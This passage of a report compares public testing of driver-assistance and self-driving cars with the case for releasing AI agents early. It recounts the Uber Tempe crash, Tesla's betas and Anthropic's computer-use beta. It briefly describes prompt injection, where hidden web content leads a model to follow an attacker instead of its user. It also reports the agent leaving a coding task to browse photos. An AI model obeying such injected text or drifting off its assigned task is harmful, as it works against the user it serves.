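# Public testing of driver-assistance and self-driving cars as a precedent for releasing AI agents

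## The case for early release and the three driving programmes

Since the 2010s, companies have put unfinished driving automation on public roads. Some tested prototypes with paid staff at the wheel. Others sold software to car owners, who have to watch it while it steers, and a few now run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Thousands of driverless cars travel on American streets, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. These programmes have produced a long public record of crash investigations, recalls, court cases and mileage figures, much of it about how people behave around a machine that works most of the time.

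AI developers now face a similar choice about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's mistakes, such as deleting a file or paying the wrong account, can do harm that a mistaken sentence in a chat window usually doesn't. Developers have nonetheless argued for releasing agents early. The early-release argument is that a capability should be released while systems are weak, so that its problems come to light while the harm is small. Cars are the best-documented earlier case of imperfect autonomy in public use, so they offer some evidence on whether early release works and under what conditions.

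### What the developers argue

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly made the case for early release in October 2024. It had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate a computer roughly as a person does. The model receives screenshots, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, then clicks and types. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced this as a public beta, which means unfinished software released to ordinary users (here, software developers) who find its faults in real use. The company called the feature experimental and error-prone, and said it was releasing it early to get feedback.

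The capability was weak. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of how well AI models use computers, while people generally score 70 to 75%. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, the model clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another recording, it left a coding task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

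Anthropic explained why it released computer use in a companion post, *Developing a computer use model*. Computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so Anthropic was mainly concerned about present-day harm rather than new catastrophic risks. Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels (unrelated to the driving levels below), and higher levels require stricter safeguards. It judged that Claude with computer use still needed only Level 2 safeguards, but later models might need Level 3 or 4. Anthropic thought it was "likely better to introduce computer use now" because, if it waited for those later models, it would first encounter the feature's faults in a model capable of serious damage.

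The case for early release compares releasing now with releasing later. It omits the options of never releasing and of a long period of closed testing, so it is most persuasive to someone who already accepts that such agents are coming. Anthropic's staff had also identified one of the main dangers, prompt injection, before the launch. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or other content, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Public use could show how often this happens and to whom, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than discovering the problem.

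OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, makes the general case for early release. It contrasts two pictures of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person. In the discontinuous picture, AI leaps from toy problems to world-changing ones, and developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In the continuous picture, each system is somewhat more useful than the last. OpenAI takes the continuous view, so it favours iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and concludes that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

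OpenAI qualified this by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also wrote that if a future model's risks became unacceptable, it might deploy the model only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The comparison with cars is partly OpenAI's own, since it listed autonomous vehicles, aerospace and nuclear power among the fields whose layered safeguards it draws on.

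### Brundage's objection

OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking was its own handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about that release, publicly disagreed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his objection that nobody had based the caution on a belief that AGI would arrive in a jump. The company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which amounts to iterative deployment.

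Documents from the time support his account of the sequence. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had released a version half the size of the full model, along with a paper on the effects of its decision so far. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* discusses staged release and names other groups that had adopted similar approaches. OpenAI released the full model some months later.

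Some researchers in 2019 dismissed OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the harms the company feared did not occur. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

Brundage worried more about how the retelling would affect decisions inside the company. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of needless caution, the next person who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will ship. He called this a "very dangerous mentality" for advanced systems. The blogger thezvi takes a related view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, although he supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions and only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.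 He distinguishes closed deployment, where the developer has much better options if something goes wrong, from open release. The critics of 2019 wanted all of GPT-2 released openly at once, and a developer cannot take back a model that other people have already downloaded.

### Three premises

The early-release argument comes down to three premises:

1. Weak systems do little harm when they fail.
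2. The faults of weak systems teach lessons that still apply to stronger ones.
3. The developer and society act on those lessons before the stakes rise.

The argument for early release depends on all of them. A release that hurts nobody but yields no lasting lesson only postpones the problem, and so does one that yields a good lesson the developer never uses.

Critics have disputed each part of the case for early release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully mitigated it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told her that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that pattern. If they don't, lessons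 from earlier releases may not apply to later ones.

The most sweeping objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards human extinction as a real risk of advanced AI. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) uses OpenAI's own appeal to uncertainty to argue that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, the developer should wait until it knows how to avoid that instead of learning along the way. The driving record can't settle this objection, because a crash may kill several people but leaves everybody else able to investigate and change the design. It is relevant to the more ordinary case, where failures do limited damage and the question is what people learn from them and how fast.

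### Who has to catch the error

The two kinds of driving automation that matter here differ mainly in whether a person or the system corrects the system's mistakes. SAE International, an engineering association, maintains the scale used to distinguish them. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person reasonably could).

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) breaks driving into steering, control of speed, and the work of watching the road and responding to what happens on it. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but there are some events it can't recognize or respond to. The driver therefore has to watch throughout and step in. At Level 4, automated driving, the system does all the driving within set limits. It also handles its own failures: if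 a component breaks or the car is about to leave its limits, the system brings the car to a safe stop, for instance on the shoulder, without help from anyone. (Level 3 lies between them. The system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request.)

In its chart *Levels of Automation*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride."

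So a Level 2 car can have a serious flaw and still be safe if the supervisor notices in time. In this report, a supervisor is the person who should notice a system's errors and step in, whether that is a paid test operator, a car owner or an agent's user.

 

Safety at Level 2 therefore depends on the car and the person together, and tests of the software alone can't establish it.

SAE International assigns these roles according to how a feature is designed, whatever people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. The manufacturer also chooses the feature's level. In SAE's view, no complete set of tests could verify that level, so it reflects the manufacturer's intent. A company can therefore make a person responsible for catching errors by designing and describing the product that way, whether or not people are good at catching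 them.

The other half of a system's description is what engineers call its "operational design domain", meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Limits like these can make a hard problem easy, so a high level doesn't by itself show that a system is sophisticated. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades.

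Level 4 systems will not operate outside their limits, but SAE's definition of Level 2 does not require this. A maker may design a Level 2 feature for motorways, say so in the manual, and rely on the driver not to use it elsewhere.

Anthropic's 2024 beta looks closer to Level 2 on both counts. The company told users to take precautions against prompt injection and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks, which left them much of the supervision and much of the choice of where to use the feature. It also set some limits itself, including software to detect misuse and measures to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains or dealing with government websites.

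### What the two federal agencies can do

Most of NHTSA's considerable power over cars applies after they go on sale. Owens described the system in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* in early 2021, when he was the agency's deputy administrator. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without advance approval from the federal government. Those standards cover a relatively small part of a vehicle. Everything else falls under a general rule against unreasonable risk to safety, which NHTSA enforces by investigating possible defects. It can require a recall, the formal correction of a defect, which for software is often an over-the-air update. The states decide how vehicles may operate on their roads.

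Under these rules a company can sell a new driving feature without first proving to the government that it is safe. This is similar to the burden of proof that worried Brundage. Owens defended the arrangement by arguing that regulators can't write sound tests for immature technology. He cited early airbag rules, which NHTSA wrote without important information and which led to deaths. His point is serious, but it also means that formal rules come late, while the argument for early release relies on society responding early.

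In 2016, NHTSA discussed a possible new power to approve vehicles before sale, which it called a departure from self-certification. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes, according to NTSB's *Who We Are and What We Do*. It investigates only some road crashes, and may choose one because it involves new technology such as automated driving. The NTSB cannot write rules or issue fines, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, so its findings change a product only if a company, a state or NHTSA acts on them.

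### Three programmes

Uber, the ride-hailing company, tested prototypes that it hoped to turn into driverless taxis. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over when the software failed. Under SAE's rules, a prototype of a Level 4 system counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, but the operator's task was much the same as a Level 2 driver's. One of these prototypes was involved in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

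Tesla sells driver assistance to the public under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and it released some of this software as public betas. The customer supervises the software. Despite these names, NHTSA still told consumers in 2026 that they could not buy a self-driving car. Tesla has also moved beyond supervised driving. In September 2026, Karl Bode wrote on the site Techdirt that its automated taxi, the Cybercab, was already deployed in Austin.

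Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service within set areas. It has grown by staged expansion, which means widening use by place, condition or user group, with a decision before each step. For example, FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reported that Waymo had tested in Washington, D.C. for two years with drivers in the cars, as the law required. The bill would permit driverless testing next and then a limited passenger service, with a cap of 800 autonomous vehicles across all companies.

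| Programme | Who supervises | Who bears the risk | What limits use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's road tests | A paid operator at the wheel | The operator and other road users | Uber's choice of routes and its rules for operators |
| Tesla's driver assistance | The customer who is driving | The people in the car and other road users | Largely Tesla's instructions and the driver's judgment |
| Waymo's driverless service | Nobody in the car; the system handles its own failures | Passengers and other road users | Operating limits that the system enforces, plus local law |

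In all three programmes, pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having agreed to take part, unlike the operator who took a job, the Tesla owner who bought a product and the Waymo passenger who ordered a ride.

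## The 2018 Uber crash: how a trained test operator failed to supervise

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's prototype driving software, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the paid operator at the wheel, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

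The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the drive from the car's logs and cameras. The case is evidence against the idea that choosing better supervisors will make imperfect automation safe. Uber had selected Vasquez, trained her for at least three weeks, forbidden her to use a phone at the wheel and pointed a camera at her. She had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times.

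### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class (a vehicle, for example, usually continues along its lane). The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way.

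The software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. Whenever it reclassified an object, it dropped the object's tracking history and treated it as if it had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
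| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
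| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking from left to right across the road, but the software kept discarding them. When a classification did hold for a moment, the goal that came with it put her on a path up the neighbouring lane. The plan at 1.5 seconds would have steered the car to the right, which was the way she was walking. (The gradual loss of speed in the log had nothing to do with her. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.)

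At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. This triggered "action suppression", a one-second pause that Uber had programmed. During the pause the software held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The pause began without any alert, according to the NTSB's final report, which contradicts the description in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* of the car alerting the operator during that second. The alarm came when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had already looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

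### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, and had capped how fast braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching the full permitted braking took 1.4 seconds. Tempe police found that the car itself could brake at about 0.92 g on that road.

The distances below are calculated from those figures and were not published by the NTSB. A car at speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* stops in *v*²/2*a*. At 2.5 seconds the car was doing 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, so applying the full permitted braking at once would have stopped it in 19.9² ÷ 14, about 28 m. With the gradual build-up, it would have covered roughly 26 m in the first 1.4 seconds and another 16 m before stopping.

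| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Needed at 7 m/s², applied at once | Needed at 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | Needed at 0.92 g, applied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 50 m | 28 m | 42 m | 22 m |
| 1.2 | About 23 m | 27 m | 40 m | 21 m |

With 2.5 seconds left, even the gentle braking Uber permitted would have stopped the car short of her if the system had predicted the collision. At 1.2 seconds, that braking could no longer stop it in time, although braking as hard as the tyres' grip allowed might just have stopped it 2 m short of her. That margin is too thin to rely on, since real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, but a car braking that hard would have hit her much more slowly.

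Removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little. If the software had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its other limits, the braking force would still have been increasing when the car reached the pedestrian, and the car would have hit her at roughly 34 mph (again a calculated figure). The limits made sense for a system that predicts hazards early, but this one was still bad at prediction, so avoiding a crash depended almost entirely on the person in the driver's seat.

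### How the operator became the last safeguard

Uber introduced the pause because prototype software produces false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. Rear-end collisions were already the most common type of crash in Uber's test fleet.

The next restriction is harder to defend. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash when the pause ended, the software applied it. If not, the software sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently, and it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in these situations. Yet the software did not warn her when it first recognized an emergency.

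Volvo equipped every XC90 of that model with a system that warned of a collision ahead and braked automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. In Uber's cars, this system worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber both considered it incompatible with Uber's system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands.

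An ordinary Volvo XC90 with its emergency braking on would probably have protected Herzberg better than the test car did. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB's report, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, slightly below the test car's speed on the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

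The remaining safeguard was a second operator. When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two operators in each car, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat who logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber merged the two jobs. A new dashboard tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and with one operator per car Uber could run more cars.

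Uber had removed the second operator, whose official job was to take notes. The NTSB counted that operator as a safety layer because a second person watching the road could warn the driver and might discourage phone use. It also pointed out that the remaining operator now had to glance away from the road to use the tablet. Uber relied on operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague aboard to see a violation.

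The Volvo system, harder braking or a second operator could each have partly made up for the lack of the other two. Uber tested without all three while its software still could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk.

### How Uber checked its operators

On the night of the crash, Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance of the night lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, when nothing went wrong.

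Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on the operator's account throughout the drive. She told investigators she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows no interaction at that time. According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, a critical analysis of the official findings, she said she was using the messaging app Slack to communicate with Uber's base for work.

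A camera in every car recorded the operator, so Uber could have found out how its operators behaved. Managers were supposed to review the video at random, but Uber told the NTSB that they did so infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation, and that it kept records only when they found a violation. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Nobody had reported or disciplined her, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

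The results of Uber's few checks should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, but it made too few checks to tell whether only a few operators broke the rule or many did so unnoticed. Under Uber's disciplinary policy, using a phone while operating a test vehicle would result in dismissal, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

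According to the same document, Uber's self-driving division had a technical system-safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations took on the safety manager's duties without experience in safety management. Uber applied its drug-testing policy inconsistently and never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, though the NTSB ruled out fatigue and drug impairment on her part as factors. Instead of a safety plan, the division had Uber's corporate values, which included "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." This is close to the case for early release, but it is only true of an organisation that has people whose job is to study the failures.

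### The earlier crashes and Miller's warning

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, none of them much like the Tempe crash. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, passing pedestrians vandalized stationary cars. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out from a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

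Efrati, in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the division's testing operations, warned executives five days before the crash that the software was dangerous and the operators poorly trained. Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal, according to extracts in Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. Smart Cities Dive reported that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and that Miller listed incidents the company had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along a pavement. He also asked Uber to bring back the second operator, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

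Damage every other day would mean about a dozen cases in February alone, which is hard to reconcile with 37 in a year and a half. The gap may be partly due to the official figure covering only autonomous mode, while Miller blamed operators as well as the technology. The Information published his email and, according to Fortune (2018), had checked his claims with current and former employees. Regardless of the correct number, counting crashes was a poor way to judge this risk. Miller looked at near misses, discipline and how the company handled incidents, and he identified the lack of a second operator as a problem before anyone had died.

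### The probable cause and Green's objection

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, in which supervisors monitor automation less closely after long experience of it working. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

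Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. If so, Green argues, her inattention resulted from the job Uber had designed, and Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than she did. He suspects that the investigators followed a tradition of calling the last failure before an accident its "probable cause" and everything earlier a contributing factor. He says they applied even this rule inconsistently. The NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross as a contributing factor and didn't list the software's errors at all, though both also came just before the impact.

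The NTSB can partly answer this criticism, because its investigations do not assign fault or legal liability. Its finding that Vasquez failed to watch the road is also true, but it is the least useful part of the conclusion for preventing another crash. If Uber had replaced Vasquez and changed nothing else, another operator would have sat alone in the same car, with the same software and the same unwatched camera. The criticism also has some practical importance, because readers tend to remember the main cause a report names, and Vasquez later faced criminal charges.

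Green goes too far in calling Vasquez's behaviour inevitable. Attention drifts involuntarily on a monotonous route, but playing a television programme during the drive is a choice, and Uber had explicitly forbidden it. His argument also depends on the automation being highly reliable. That fits the single handover recorded on Vasquez's last trip, but is hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that operators were taking control every one to three miles.

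He also claims that even an attentive supervisor would probably have hit Herzberg, given the dark clothing, the low light and the surprise of a person walking into the car's path. The NTSB disagreed. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and start braking. The lower figure is for a driver who doesn't notice her until the car leaves a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 74 m away. The 2-second figure is, if anything, cautious, because the car needed about 22 m to stop at 0.92 g, which by simple arithmetic leaves about 2.6 seconds to react.

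The evidence on visibility is weaker. An officer in the same car, at the same time of night, could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 m) away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there. An alert driver would have had a good chance of stopping or at least slowing, but it is much less certain that an operator who was watching the road, but had become less alert after dozens of uneventful laps, would have reacted in time.

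In a concurring statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber of complacency. He thought the company had removed the second operator partly because the tests were going so well. Uber itself cited the tablet and its wish to run more cars, so his account is an inference. But Uber did withdraw a safeguard that had not visibly been needed, much as Vasquez looked away for longer because earlier glances away had caused no harm.

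### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash, and it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing on 20 December, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph. It had previously tested at up to 45 mph.

By then Uber had changed most of the software behaviour described above. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause and allowed the software to brake when it could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it. It also let braking build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² ceiling stayed in place, braking under the new limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 22 mph (own calculation). Better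 prediction mattered more. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

Uber also restored the safeguards it had removed. It changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car again, and the passenger's duties now included watching the road. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, set up a safety department independent of the development team, and gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing.

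This is strong evidence that a developer can learn from a public failure within nine months, but weaker evidence that Uber needed the failure to learn. Uber's staff already knew that people crossed in the middle of the road. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The early-release argument depends on developers acting on such information. In Tempe, the people who trained the operators had it, but Uber had not changed the software in response.

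Engineers also solved the incompatibility with Volvo's braking once Uber made a fix a condition of driving. Uber made its reforms after a death and after Arizona's governor suspended its testing, which gave it reasons to act that Miller's email had not.

In testimony prepared for the Senate in November 2019, the NTSB (2019) acknowledged Uber's improvements but remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies testing self-driving cars. In its report, the agency made recommendations to federal and state authorities and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected that to take until 2024. Another developer acquired Uber's self-driving division in the meantime, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and the agency closed the recommendation in April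 2024.

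## Tesla's public betas: what was released, to whom and under what limits

Since 2015, Tesla has sent unfinished driving software to customers' cars over the air and told the customers to supervise it, which is much the same job that Uber paid its test operators to do. Tesla has used data from the cars to improve the next version. It gave more people access over time and placed few limits on where they could use the software. But Tesla's own taxis, which began carrying passengers in 2025, stay inside boundaries that the company sets.

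### Autopilot from 2015

Tesla built the sensors into its cars before it had the software to use them. From October 2014 the Model S came with a forward camera and radar, to allow the "incremental introduction of self-driving technology" (ITS International, *Your Tesla Autopilot has arrived*, 2015). On 14 October 2015, Tesla sent Autopilot to as many as 60,000 owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The car could now steer within a motorway lane, match its speed to the traffic, and change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator. The NTSB classes this combination as Level 2.

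Owners needed a car with the right equipment and had to switch the feature on, since Tesla left it off by default, but they took no test. Tesla told them that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands’ with autopilot software* reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the steering function a "public beta".

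Musk's advice about keeping hands on the wheel was less firm than the company's statement about responsibility. GPS World reported that he told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "at this early stage", but Top Gear quoted him saying that in slow traffic the system worked "almost to the point where you can take your hands off the wheel". He expected some people to let go anyway, and OSNews quoted him as saying "We do not advise that." Videos of near misses appeared online within days.

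Safety engineers call this foreseeable misuse, meaning use that breaks the instructions but that the maker could have expected from the design. Musk already expected it on the day of the launch, and Tesla relied on advice and dashboard alerts to prevent it.

### What "beta" meant, and how the programme works

Musk defined "beta" twice within ten days. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Beta Will Be Complete After, Uh, One Billion Miles* (2016) reported that on 10 July 2016 he wrote that it meant any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving. On 20 July, in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he said Tesla would remove the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. Tesla could meet the first test without improving the software, because a fleet driving 3 million miles a day, roughly his figure for Tesla's, would cover a billion miles in eleven months.

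In the same essay he wrote that Autopilot was not beta software in the normal sense, because each version went through extensive internal validation before customers received it. He said Tesla used the word partly to "decrease complacency", which made the label a warning to drivers as well.

Customers in the programme switch the software on and supervise it. Their cars record situations on the road and send some of the data to Tesla. Tesla's engineers use the data to train and test a new version, which they then send to the cars over the air, and the cycle repeats. An update can also allow cars that people already own to use the software in more conditions. For example, Fortune (2017) reported in March that an update had raised Autosteer's top speed from 55 to 80 mph.

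Before customers could use Autopilot, their cars had already gathered data over millions of miles with a person driving, according to CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?* (2016). Tesla could therefore collect recordings of unusual roads and traffic without releasing a beta. Public release adds information about what the software does when in control and how ordinary owners behave while it drives.

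Musk defended the public beta by arguing that nothing could substitute for real-world experience, even after extensive testing in the laboratory and in Tesla's own test fleet. He also wrote that Autopilot, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so delaying it for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible". This goes further than the usual case for early release, because Musk claimed that Autopilot was already saving lives. But his claim applies only to correct use, and a public beta also includes drivers who use the system incorrectly.

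### Why Tesla set few limits on place

Tesla's owner's manual said Autosteer was for fully attentive drivers on motorways and other controlled-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on along many other roads, as long as the car could detect the lanes.

After the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for (CFJC Today, *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash*, 2017). HackerNoon interpreted this as essentially telling Tesla to make Autopilot difficult or impossible to use outside those conditions. Tesla promised to evaluate the recommendations and to keep telling customers they had to "remain attentive at all times" (Fortune, 2017).

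Tesla later told the NTSB that it had not added such restrictions because the driver of a Level 2 system decides where it is suitable to use, so operating limits don't apply. This fits SAE's definitions, but it makes the driver responsible for judging both whether the car is making a mistake at any given moment and whether the software should be on at all on a particular road. Owners are badly placed to make the second judgment because they don't have the manufacturer's test results, only a manual and their experience of some uneventful trips.

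Tesla probably also had practical reasons not to restrict the feature to certain roads. If the purpose of wide use is to find rare situations, allowing only well-understood roads would exclude many of them. Customers who had paid for the feature also wanted to use it where they lived. Neither reason means that limits were technically impossible, and Tesla did set some based on speed.

The NTSB raised the issue again in 2020, when it asked for an evaluation of whether Autopilot's operating limits, foreseeable misuse and drivers' ability to use it outside its intended conditions posed a safety risk, according to CollisionWeek (2020). NHTSA later concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was a poor match for Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". Either stricter supervision or narrower limits would have reduced that mismatch.

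### The beta moves to city streets

In October 2020 Tesla released a beta from its Full Self-Driving (FSD) package, for which owners had paid up to $10,000, to a small group of customers in its early-access programme. Autopilot mainly followed lanes, but the FSD beta also drove through junctions and city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla warned in its release notes that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time. As Hetzner (2021) explained in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*, the driver remained liable for any crash.

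Tesla kept this first release small and chose who took part, but it did not limit the difficulty of the roads. A developer starting with the easiest conditions would not have begun on city streets, where the car meets more kinds of people and vehicles and a driver may have very little time to correct a bad turn.

Version 9 followed in July 2021. Musk told users that there would be "unknown issues, so please be paranoid". It's hard for drivers to stay vigilant when a car usually gets things right, and the name "Full Self-Driving" suggested that they didn't need to.

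### The dispute of 2021

Consumer Reports objected to that release within about a week, in *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. Its experts had watched owners' videos in which cars missed turns, scraped against bushes and headed towards parked cars. In one video, the software abruptly handed control back to the driver. Jake Fisher, who directed the organisation's car testing, said customers were "paying to be test engineers" without adequate protection. He wanted Tesla to check in real time that drivers were watching the road, and he worried that even a glance at the new on-screen graphics could take their eyes off it for too long.

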